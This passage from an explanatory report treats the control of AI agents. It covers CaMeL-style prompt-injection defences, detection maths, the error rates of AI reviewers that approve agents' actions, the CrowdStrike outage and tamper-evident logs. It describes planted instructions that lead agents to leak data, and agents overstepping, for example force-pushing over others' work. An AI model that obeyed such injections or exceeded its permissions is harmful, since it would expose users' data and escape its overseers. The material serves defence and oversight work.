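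Randori, an agent by Garby and colleagues, allows explicit exceptions in its plan. It can "endorse" a particular piece of untrusted data, meaning it treats that data as trustworthy for a stated purpose. The plan includes each endorsement before the agent reads any untrusted data, so a reviewer can find it. Randori completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules on, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both involved the same task, in which the user tells the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies and the attacker replaces the file. Without the endorsement, both the attack and the genuine payment fail.

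Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" at the start and changes it to "poor" only if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL labels a variable only when the program changes it, so if the balance is high, the variable stays unlabelled. The program can then send it to anyone, even though its value shows that the balance is not low. An attacker who cannot write the plan would find this hard to exploit, but the rules still cover less than they appear to. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter in Lean and proved that it tracks information correctly for every program in its language. The guarantee does not cover data that a plan endorses or sources that a developer has labelled wrongly.

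Chains of agents create another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent's privileged model never read the instruction, but its program pasted the summary into a message to the agent that handles notifications. Although each agent followed its own rules, the notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and added a step to its plan that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The hospital would face the same risk if its containment agent described an alert to a sub-agent in ordinary prose.

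Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks anything from a tool from entering an instruction. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL protection and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points.

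The averages combine very different results for different models. Without any defence, attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 36.1% of cases, Fable 5 in 1.5% and GPT-5.5 in none. A defence would therefore have given GPT-5.5 users no measurable added protection on this benchmark. But the benchmark uses fixed attacks, while real attackers adapt to their target. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale tests in which adaptive attacks succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model. The threat from adaptive attackers is the main argument for structural separation.

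Other work extends the method to new settings. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a screen. The privileged model writes the whole plan, including its branches, before a quarantined model looks at any screenshot. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent writes its program in Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that could send classified data somewhere forbidden. The compiler does this before the program runs, whereas a check during execution might stop the program after it has done part of its work.

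Partial implementations of CaMeL may not keep its benefits. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version that derived rules from the user's request and applied them to commands, but left out the quarantined model and the interpreter. Attacks against this version succeeded about as often as with no defence.

### Mistakes that the rules allow

A checker enforces only written rules, and people find it easier to write rules about actions than about consequences. The hospital's agent may not touch servers, but it may lock any account for up to four hours, including accounts that programs use. If it locks the account that the pharmacy's dispensing software uses to reach its database, the software stops working, even though the agent has not touched the server. The console allows the request, and a solver would find no violation, because the rule permits locking any account.

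The hospital can exclude such accounts once someone has thought of them. It could also have an AI model draft rules from its policy documents, and these rules would cover more cases than a busy manager could. Zhou and Zhang note that the checks are correct only if the translation preserves the documents' intended meaning, and a person who knows the hospital has to confirm that.

Other mistakes would get past any set of rules the hospital could write. If the agent mistakes an operating theatre's new imaging program for malware, a rule against isolations during surgery would prevent the worst outcome. But the console would still allow the mistaken isolation after the surgery, because the rule only restricts when isolations can happen and doesn't check whether the program is malware.

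## Measuring whether decisions, and the checks on them, are correct

The hospital can compare the request with the grant to check whether an isolation was permitted, but someone has to examine the laptop to find out whether the isolation was correct.

Suppose an analyst examines every laptop that the containment agent considered in a month and finds that the agent isolated some healthy laptops and left some compromised ones connected. The grant may have permitted all of these decisions, because it allows the agent to isolate staff laptops but does not require it to.

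Few hospitals can do that much analysis, so they learn about some mistakes much sooner than others. A nurse whose laptop has gone offline calls the help desk within minutes, but nobody reports an intruder who has stayed hidden. An error rate based on complaints will therefore include most of the false alarms and hardly any of the missed attacks.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose the hospital's systems record a million events a day, such as sign-ins and program launches, and ten of them are real attacks. The agent's detector raises an alarm for 99% of attacks and for 0.1% of harmless events. In a day it produces:

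- **Real alarms:** 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- **False alarms:** 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- **Share of alarms that are real:** 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 ≈ 1%

The detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless events, but about 99% of its alarms are false because harmless events outnumber attacks by 100,000 to one. The proportion of events that are attacks is called the base rate, and overlooking it when interpreting an alarm is the base-rate fallacy.

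Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked out what this means for security. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, the probability that an alarm is real follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

His example was a small site with a few tens of workstations that produced a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, only two-thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% at a rate of one in 1,000. He expected the problem to last because faster computers would produce more records, while intrusions would probably not grow as quickly.

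Catching more attacks barely improves these figures. If the hospital's detector caught all ten attacks, it would raise only one more real alarm every ten days. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would leave about ten false alarms a day, so half of all alarms would be real.

The agent should not isolate a laptop after every alarm. A thousand alarms a day is about 42 an hour, so if each concerned a different laptop, the agent would reach its limit of 20 in under half an hour. Nearly all of those laptops would be healthy, and the console would then block the agent from isolating a compromised one.

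A second test can help a lot. Suppose the agent investigates each alarm, correctly dismisses 99% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the real ones. About ten false alarms and 9.4 real ones remain. The second test does so well because one in a hundred of the cases it examines is real, compared with one in 100,000 at the start. But it has to use different evidence, because if it only rereads the log entry that triggered the alarm, it will probably repeat the detector's mistake.

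### Choosing a threshold

An agent that estimates the probability of an intrusion needs a threshold above which it acts. Raising the threshold makes it isolate fewer healthy laptops but miss more intruders.

The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose leaving an intruder connected costs the hospital *k* times as much as isolating a healthy laptop. If *p* is the probability that an intruder controls the laptop, isolating it is worthwhile when:

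*p* × *k* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

If leaving an intruder on a laptop is 50 times as harmful as losing the laptop, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. An alarm with a 1% chance of being real is below that. In an operating theatre, losing a laptop could be as harmful as leaving an intruder on it, which would make *k* 1 and the threshold 50%.

The calculation works only if the agent's estimates are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the laptops it rates at 90% turn out to be compromised. The hospital can test this on past cases. If only six in ten of those laptops were compromised, the hospital should correct the estimates before applying a threshold.

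A poor checker may have no useful threshold when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment with AI reviewers of software patches, in which ordinary code applied thresholds based on how bad each kind of mistake was assumed to be. When accepting a bad patch was treated as equally bad as rejecting a good one, the system accepted 58% to 68% of patches, depending on the reviewer. When accepting a bad patch was treated as ten times as bad, every version of the system rejected every patch. At that ratio, a reviewer should accept a patch only if it is more than 91% likely to be good, and Vaughan considers rejecting everything correct for reviewers that cannot separate good patches from bad ones well enough.

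A checker that blocks every request never approves a bad one, so a low false-approval rate means little without the false-block rate beside it.

### How many clean cases are enough

Most organisations review only a sample of decisions. Suppose an analyst checks *n* randomly chosen isolations and finds no mistakes. The agent may still make some, and the sample limits how many. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*:

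| Cases checked, with no mistakes | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At 20 isolations a night, the hospital would need 150 nights to collect 3,000 cases. One mistake in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the hospital would need about 4,700 cases to support the same claim.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent. When a worm infects 25 laptops and the agent isolates them all for the same reason, the hospital learns roughly as much as it would from one case. The count should restart when the supplier replaces the agent's model. The rule also assumes that the analyst recognises every mistake. If she overlooks half of them, the limit doubles to 6 ÷ *n*.

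Random sampling works badly for measuring missed attacks. The hospital's detector misses one attack every ten days, among ten million harmless events. An analyst could check 3,000 randomly chosen quiet events, find no attacks, and correctly conclude that fewer than 0.1% of all quiet events are attacks. But with a million events a day, her result is useless because it is consistent with nearly 1,000 missed attacks a day.

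The hospital can measure misses by staging attacks of its own. If it stages 300 and the agent catches them all, the agent probably misses fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind. The result does not cover methods the testers did not think of.

### Results from automated containment and code review

Microsoft reports 99% precision for the containment actions of Defender, its own product. Because Defender weighs many signals before it acts, it can achieve this even though attacks are rare. But precision does not count the attacks that Defender never contained, so a product that acted only on the most blatant attacks could reach 100% and still miss most intrusions.

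Accuracy can mislead even more when an AI model does alert triage (deciding which alerts deserve an analyst's time). If a model dismissed all 1,010 of the hospital's daily alarms as harmless, it would be right 99% of the time but miss every attack. A buyer should ask how many real attacks the model dismissed, and who established that they were real.

*RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports results from automated decisions at Meta, though they concern changes to the company's own software. AI tools helped raise the amount of code per developer by 105.9% in a year, and a shrinking share of changes received a timely review. Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to review changes automatically. It reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released over 331,000 of them. The released changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people had reviewed.

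This does not show that RADAR reviews code fifty times better than people do. RADAR considers how risky a change is, and about 200,000 of the changes it reviewed did not go through. If people mostly handle the risky changes, their changes will cause more incidents even if they review them well. For a fair comparison, Meta would have to assign similar changes at random to RADAR or to a person. A hospital's figures will be biased toward its agent in the same way if the agent handles the easy alerts and analysts handle the hard ones.

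### When the checker is wrong too

Suppose the containment agent is wrong in 2% of its decisions, and the hospital adds an AI reviewer that catches 90% of mistakes. Out of 10,000 decisions, 200 are wrong. The reviewer catches 180 of them and 20 remain, an error rate of 0.2%.

The 90% may have come from a test on a general collection of mistakes, and the agent's own mistakes may be harder to catch. If the agent and the reviewer run on similar models, both may mistake the same imaging program for malware. If, as a result, the reviewer catches only 40% of the agent's mistakes, 120 mistakes remain in 10,000 decisions, or 1.2%. The hospital would believe its error rate was 0.2% when it was actually six times as high.

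The reviewer will also block some correct decisions. If it wrongly blocks 1% of the 9,800 correct ones, it makes 98 false blocks. If it catches 40% of the real mistakes, it stops 80 of them, so most of its blocks are wrong. For a containment agent, a false block can leave an intruder connected.

Code generators and reviewers often share a model. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are part of the same model, Codex. The reviewer examines every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, and more than 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. Those reactions show that developers find the comments useful, but they can't be used to count the bugs that the generator, the reviewer and the developers all missed.

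Trębacz also reports that the reviewer did significantly better when it could see the whole code repository than when it saw only the change. The hospital could likewise give its reviewer evidence that the agent lacks, such as the IT department's list of newly installed software. The hospital should measure the overlap by testing the reviewer on mistakes the agent has actually made.

### Published error rates for action review

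Two companies that make coding agents have published error rates for AI reviewers that approve or block an agent's actions in place of the user. Both companies introduced the reviewers partly because users were approving requests without paying much attention.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewer for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Actions that only read files and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. An AI model reviews all other actions in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it then reasons about the same information more carefully and makes the final decision.

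*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer for OpenAI's Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands. The reviewer, a separate agent, checks only requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

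The two companies' figures for the complete systems are:

| Test | False approvals | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | – | 0.4% |
| Claude Code: 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | – |
| Claude Code: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Codex: real requests that users had approved | – | 0.9% |
| Codex: synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% | – |
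| Codex: synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | – |

The table does not show which reviewer is better, because each company chose its own cases. OpenAI also counted a block as false whenever the user had approved the request, so if users carelessly approved some dangerous requests, some of those blocks were correct. The 0.7% false-approval rate covers three types of attack. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate rose to 9.8%, though the company considers most of the added misses too minor to block.

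The two stages of Claude Code's reviewer illustrate a threshold trade-off. The first stage alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions and approve 6.6% of the real cases of overreach. Adding the second stage cuts false blocks to 0.4% but raises false approvals to 17%. Anthropic accepts some false blocks because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task.

False blocks may still outnumber correct ones. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the reviewer blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. OpenAI advises customers whose reviewer receives too many mundane actions to adjust the sandbox first, so that common safe work never reaches the reviewer. A larger share of the remaining requests will then be dangerous, so a smaller share of blocks should be false.

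The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes mistakes that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the reviewer to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. Like agents, it had trouble with implied authority. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work.

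Anthropic tries to keep the agent from passing its errors on to the reviewer. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, so the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve something. The reviewer was worse at catching overreach when it also saw the explanations and tool results. It caught the most when it saw only the actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

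besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from an outside test of 128 scenarios, which varied in how specific the request was, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode approved 115 of 142 actions that it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the AI reviewer, because auto mode lets some kinds through automatically. Among those that did reach it, the false approval rate was still 70%. The testers deliberately included vague requests, and another AI model, with some human verification, decided which actions were wrong, so the 81% is not an estimate for ordinary work. The result shows how much the error rate depends on the mix of cases, and a company whose staff often give vague instructions should expect more than 17%.

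Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains newer figures, including a rare measurement of how far two checkers' errors overlap. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode, judging the same commands, blocked 937 of them. The testers blocked 143:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
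|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode approved** | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed, or about 5%. If their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of those. Even a person and an AI model therefore tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some look less dangerous than others.

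Anthropic also paid for two outside evaluations. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Some of the attacks came from a set that Anthropic never saw, so the gain did not come only from fixing known examples.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Ten runs of the same scenario are hardly independent. If each scenario counts as one case, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 4%, compared with about 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent. The evaluation also provides little evidence of the reviewer's effectiveness, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the newest Claude models ran without it.

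Anthropic studied real-world sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm. The agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of work they did in each. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

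### The CrowdStrike failure

A checker that used no AI approved one of the most damaging software updates on record. CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, includes a sensor on the customer's computer. The sensor runs partly inside the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company sent out a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

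Customers had authorised CrowdStrike to update its software, so the update was permitted. The company tested new versions of the sensor extensively and released them in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small configuration files that specified which new attack behaviour the sensor should look for. These files had to arrive quickly, and CrowdStrike did not release them in stages.

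CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a template that the company added to the sensor in February 2024. A template lists the fields a detection rule can examine. This one was for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. It listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

Nobody noticed the missing value for almost five months because every early rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look the value up. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases also had a wildcard in that field, and the template passed a stress test in March. The company then released four rules based on the template between 5 March and 24 April, and all four worked.

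On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field:

1. A program called the Content Validator compared the rules with the template's definition. The definition listed 21 fields, so the validator passed them.
2. The file containing the rules, Channel File 291, went out to customers' machines.
3. When Windows next reported activity of the relevant kind, the sensor tried to compare the 21st value with the rule.
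4. There were only 20 values, so the sensor read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

The validator checked the rules against an incorrect description of the sensor. The rules relied on the same description, so they shared its error, and a second validator that used it would have passed them too. Loading the new file on a single test machine and triggering the rule would have exposed the fault.

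CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing the rules: the tests in March, the earlier successful releases, and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". The earlier releases were weak evidence. None of them used the 21st field, so they were not similar to the new rules. Even if they had been similar and independent, four successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 53%.

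CrowdStrike fixed each layer. The sensor now supplies 21 values and has a check that stops it from reading past the end of the list. The tool that builds the sensor now confirms that the number of fields matches. The validator now rejects rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies. CrowdStrike also now tests every template with specific values in each field, and tests every new rule before release, not just the first one for each template.

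CrowdStrike now also releases new rules in stages. Each rule goes first to a small test group, then to successively larger groups if the company's measurements show no problems. If the company finds a problem, it withdraws the rule. Customers can choose when and where they receive these updates. If the first group in July had contained 1% of the affected machines, and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before sending the update to more groups, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, customers in the later groups wait longer for protection against a new attack.

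By 29 July about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online, but the lawsuits have lasted much longer. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of the annual report it filed in March 2026, lists several:

- **Investors** accused the company of misleading statements. A federal court in Texas dismissed the case in January 2026, and the investors did not appeal.
- **Shareholders suing on the company's behalf** brought cases against its officers and directors. Courts had paused most of these until the investors' case ended.
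- **Delta Air Lines** sued in Georgia, alleging gross negligence and computer trespass among other things. In May 2025 the court dismissed some of its claims and let others proceed, and the two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed its report.

Airline passengers also sued over delayed and cancelled flights. A federal judge dismissed their case in June 2025 because the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides their state-law claims (Clough, 2025, *CrowdStrike Escapes Flyers' IT Outage Class Action*). The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in May 2026 without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026). The passengers then asked all the court's judges to review the decision (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

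United Airlines is in a dispute with an insurer over its losses. The insurer argues that it owes nothing because third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses related to the incident through the end of January 2026, after subtracting expected insurance payments.

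## Records that outsiders can verify

CrowdStrike investigated its own failure, so the airlines and insurers that dispute the losses depend partly on records the company kept. An insurer is in the same position when a hospital's containment agent disconnects the wrong laptop. The insurer needs a record complete enough to reconstruct the decision, and a way to confirm that nobody has changed the record since.

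### What to write down

For the isolation of laptop 114, the hospital's record might contain:

| Item | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The manager's approval for the night, its limits, and the chain of agents down to the east-wing sub-agent | Who acted and for whom |
| Software version | The agent program, its AI model and the policy engine | Who acted |
| Rule applied | Version 12 of the isolation rule, which gave "allow" | Whether the act was permitted |
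| Action | Isolate laptop 114, at 2:40:07 | Whether the act was permitted |
| Approval | None required | Whether the act was permitted |
| Inputs | Three alerts, the laptop's inventory entry, eight isolations in the past hour | Whether the act was permitted and right |
| Result | Laptop offline at 2:40:09; analyst found no intruder at 10:15 | Whether the act was right |

No single entry settles whether the hospital can show all this afterwards, which depends on how it stores the record.

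The record needs the version of the rule because the hospital may change the rule next week, and an auditor has to test the request against the old one. It also needs the inputs as the agent received them, because an intruder may later edit the laptop's logs. Inputs can be bulky and may include patients' names, so the hospital can keep them in a restricted store and put only their hash in the record. Anyone who later receives the inputs can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The hash cannot restore inputs that the hospital has deleted.

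The record should also include refused requests, since 20 refused attempts to isolate a server could be the first sign that an attacker controls the agent. The console should write the entries, because it receives every request and carries out the approved ones.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a signed record of this kind, called a governance receipt. In the paper's example, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. Its token permits the launch, but version 3 of the owner's rules requires a review. The stricter result applies, so the receipt records that a person must approve the launch. The agent signs the receipt, then the service that checked the rules signs both the receipt and the agent's signature. An outsider who has the public keys and that version of the rules can repeat the check and confirm that it gives the same result.

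Repeating the check covers only the rules, not the AI model that chose the action. Kaul and colleagues also assume that nobody has taken over the checking service or stolen its keys, and they had no test results when they published. Their example receipt stops at the request for approval, so another record would have to show whether anyone gave approval and whether the campaign started.

### When each agent keeps its own log

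The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a fictional case in which several agents work together on a task, such as approving payments, and the outcome is wrong. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out the plan. Each has a limited role and the logs are fragmented, so it is hard to determine which agent or design choice caused the error.

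Suppose the hospital's agents pay $9,000 into a supplier's old bank account. The planning agent's log shows an instruction to pay invoice 881. The retrieval agent's log shows that it returned bank details, but not which document they came from. The execution agent's log shows the payment. Every entry is accurate, but the logs don't show whether the planner named the wrong supplier, the retrieval agent picked an outdated contract over the current one, or a clerk never filed the current one. If the agents were handling several invoices at once and their clocks disagreed, an investigator might not be able to match the entries across the logs.

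The agencies recommend a unified audit log for all exchanges between agents, with entries for the tools each agent used and the information it retrieved. The retrieval entry would then name the contract, and an invoice number on every entry would link the three steps. The agencies also want agents to run in environments without write access to the logs, and they want a person to review any request to delete entries.

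According to the guidance, thorough logging makes useful entries harder to find, because long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make logs very big, and much of the content is repetitive.

### Making changes detectable

A unified log also puts every record in one place, where a single administrator could alter them all. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect such changes, though it does not prevent them. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), a specification since replaced by a newer version, describes the usual construction.

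The method starts with a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a record, the same kind that ties a payment approval to one transaction. It relies on nobody being able to find two different records with the same hash. Laurie and colleagues use SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes.

Suppose the hospital logs seven isolations in a night. Its software hashes each record to get H1 to H7, then hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree:

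```
                   Root
             /              \
         H1234              H567
        /     \            /    \
     H12       H34      H56      H7
    /   \     /   \    /   \
   H1   H2   H3   H4  H5   H6
```

Changing any record changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root. The hospital signs the current root and sends it to its insurer every three hours.

Later, the hospital shows the insurer the record of the fourth isolation. An inclusion proof establishes that this record was in the log when the hospital signed the 6:00 root:

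1. The hospital sends the record, along with H3, H12 and H567.
2. The insurer hashes the record to get H4.
3. It hashes H3 and H4 together to get H34, then H12 and H34 to get H1234.
4. It hashes H1234 and H567 together and compares the result with the signed root.

If the two match, the record is the one that the hospital logged.

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Thirty levels can hold 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, records, so a proof for a log of a billion records takes about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, that is about 960 bytes. If each record were one kilobyte, the whole log would take up a terabyte.

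A consistency proof shows that the hospital has only added to the log. Suppose the log had four records at 3:00, when the insurer received the root H1234, and seven records by 6:00. The hospital sends H567, and the insurer hashes H1234 and H567 together. If the result matches the 6:00 root, the first four records have not changed. The proof is longer when the earlier log does not fill a whole branch. Going from three records to seven takes four hashes (H3, H4, H12 and H567). For a billion records, the proof never needs more than 31 hashes.

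A record has this protection only once an outsider holds a root that covers it. The hospital could alter a 3:05 record at 3:10, because the next root does not go out until 6:00. It could also keep two versions of the log and send one root to the insurer and another to a regulator. The insurer and regulator would discover this only by comparing roots. If the console never logged an isolation, neither kind of proof will reveal the omission.

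### How a break-in led to public logs

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued web certificates, and browsers around the world trusted it. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue certificates for other people's websites. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the report of the security firm that investigated, gives this sequence:

- **17 June:** The intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers.
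- **1 July:** The intruder reached the part of the network that contained the certificate-issuing servers.
- **10 July:** The intruder issued the first rogue certificate.
- **19 July:** DigiNotar detected the break-in. It went on to revoke the rogue certificates it knew about.
- **28 August:** Someone published a rogue certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had not revoked.

By then, attackers had been using the Google certificate for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and its users. Fox-IT estimated that there were about 300,000 victims, nearly all in Iran. It based this estimate on the requests browsers had sent to DigiNotar to check whether the certificate was still valid.

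DigiNotar could not establish how many certificates the intruder had issued, because the intruder had taken over all eight issuing servers and tampered with their logs, which were generally stored on the same servers. Fox-IT identified 531 rogue certificates but warned that the intruder could have done more without leaving suspicious entries. The intruder might have made certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, so nobody could rely on any certificate from those servers.

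Laurie describes the consequences in *Certificate Transparency*, a 2014 article with the same title as the specification. The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for its online services. When software makers stopped trusting the company, people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

A tamper-evident log inside DigiNotar would have helped the investigators if someone outside had held its roots. But there was a wider problem. Browsers trusted several hundred issuers, any of which could issue a certificate for any site without the owner finding out. Google's response was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs:

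1. An issuer submits a new certificate to a log.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is its operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
3. The website presents the certificate and the timestamp to visitors' browsers. A browser that enforces the system refuses a certificate without a timestamp.
4. The log adds the certificate to its Merkle tree and signs the new root.
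5. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they did not request.

The timestamp is a compromise. An inclusion proof would be stronger evidence, but to get one, issuers would have had to wait for all copies of the log to agree, which could take hours or days during an outage. Laurie reports that issuers found this delay unacceptable.

If browsers had enforced this system in 2011, they would have refused the intruder's certificate for google.com unless it was logged, and Google could have found a logged certificate within days.

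### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina created twelve certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, the network company that runs the service there. Millions of devices use that service to find websites. The certificates appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until September 2025.

According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina said it had been testing its systems and had entered the address by mistake. Someone with a certificate's private key could have impersonated the service, but only by intercepting traffic from a device that trusted Fina. Microsoft's list of trusted issuers included Fina by default, while those of Apple, Android, Mozilla and Chrome did not. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack,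 but it could not verify Fina's statement that the keys had never left its control and had been destroyed.

Cloudflare operates public logs and alerts its customers to unexpected certificates, so it should have been better at noticing than almost anyone. But its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. The company also has too many names and certificates for its staff to review by hand, and its filters did not pick out the suspicious ones well enough. It had not switched on alerts for all its own domains because they were so noisy.

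Even direct warnings did not prompt Cloudflare to investigate at first. Someone posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September, and Cloudflare received two reports over the next two days, but its staff misjudged both. The company started investigating on 3 September, after Youfu Zhang (2025) sent a report to a public mailing list. Within two days, readers of that list had pointed out more faulty Fina certificates, including some for names with spaces, which valid website names never contain.

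The discovery was also partly luck. Browsers commonly require a certificate to be in the logs, but most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not. If Fina had left the certificates out of the logs, those programs would still have accepted them, and nobody could have found them by searching.

Collecting a root every three hours would not protect the hospital's insurer any better if it never looked at a record. Reading the log is more useful if the reader also compares it with another source. For example, if ward managers list the laptops that went offline, an auditor can check that list against the log and find isolations that the console never recorded.

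### Proving which program decided

A hospital's record may name a particular version of an AI model, but an outsider has only the hospital's word that this version was running. If the hospital rents the model from another company, it may not know which version ran, because that company could substitute a cheaper one.

Hardware attestation lets an outsider check which software made a decision. When a protected program starts, the processor computes a hash of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The outsider compares this hash with the hash of the published version. To tie its decisions to the software, the program can create its own key pair, include the public key in the attestation, and sign each decision with the private key.

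The same hardware encrypts the program's memory, so whoever runs the computer cannot read or alter it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown on Nvidia's B200 chips, using models with up to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Well-configured models lost about 1% to 3% of their speed and badly configured ones lost 30% to 40%, while training slowed by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, assumed the hardware was secure and did not measure how long attestation takes.

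Anyone who relies on attestation has to trust the chip manufacturer's design and its protection of the signing keys. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that the cloud company has to secure the machines against physical attack. The signed hash covers only what the processor loaded at the start, so a program that later reads the AI model from a separate file has to check that file too. An attested agent running the right software can still follow instructions in a malicious email.

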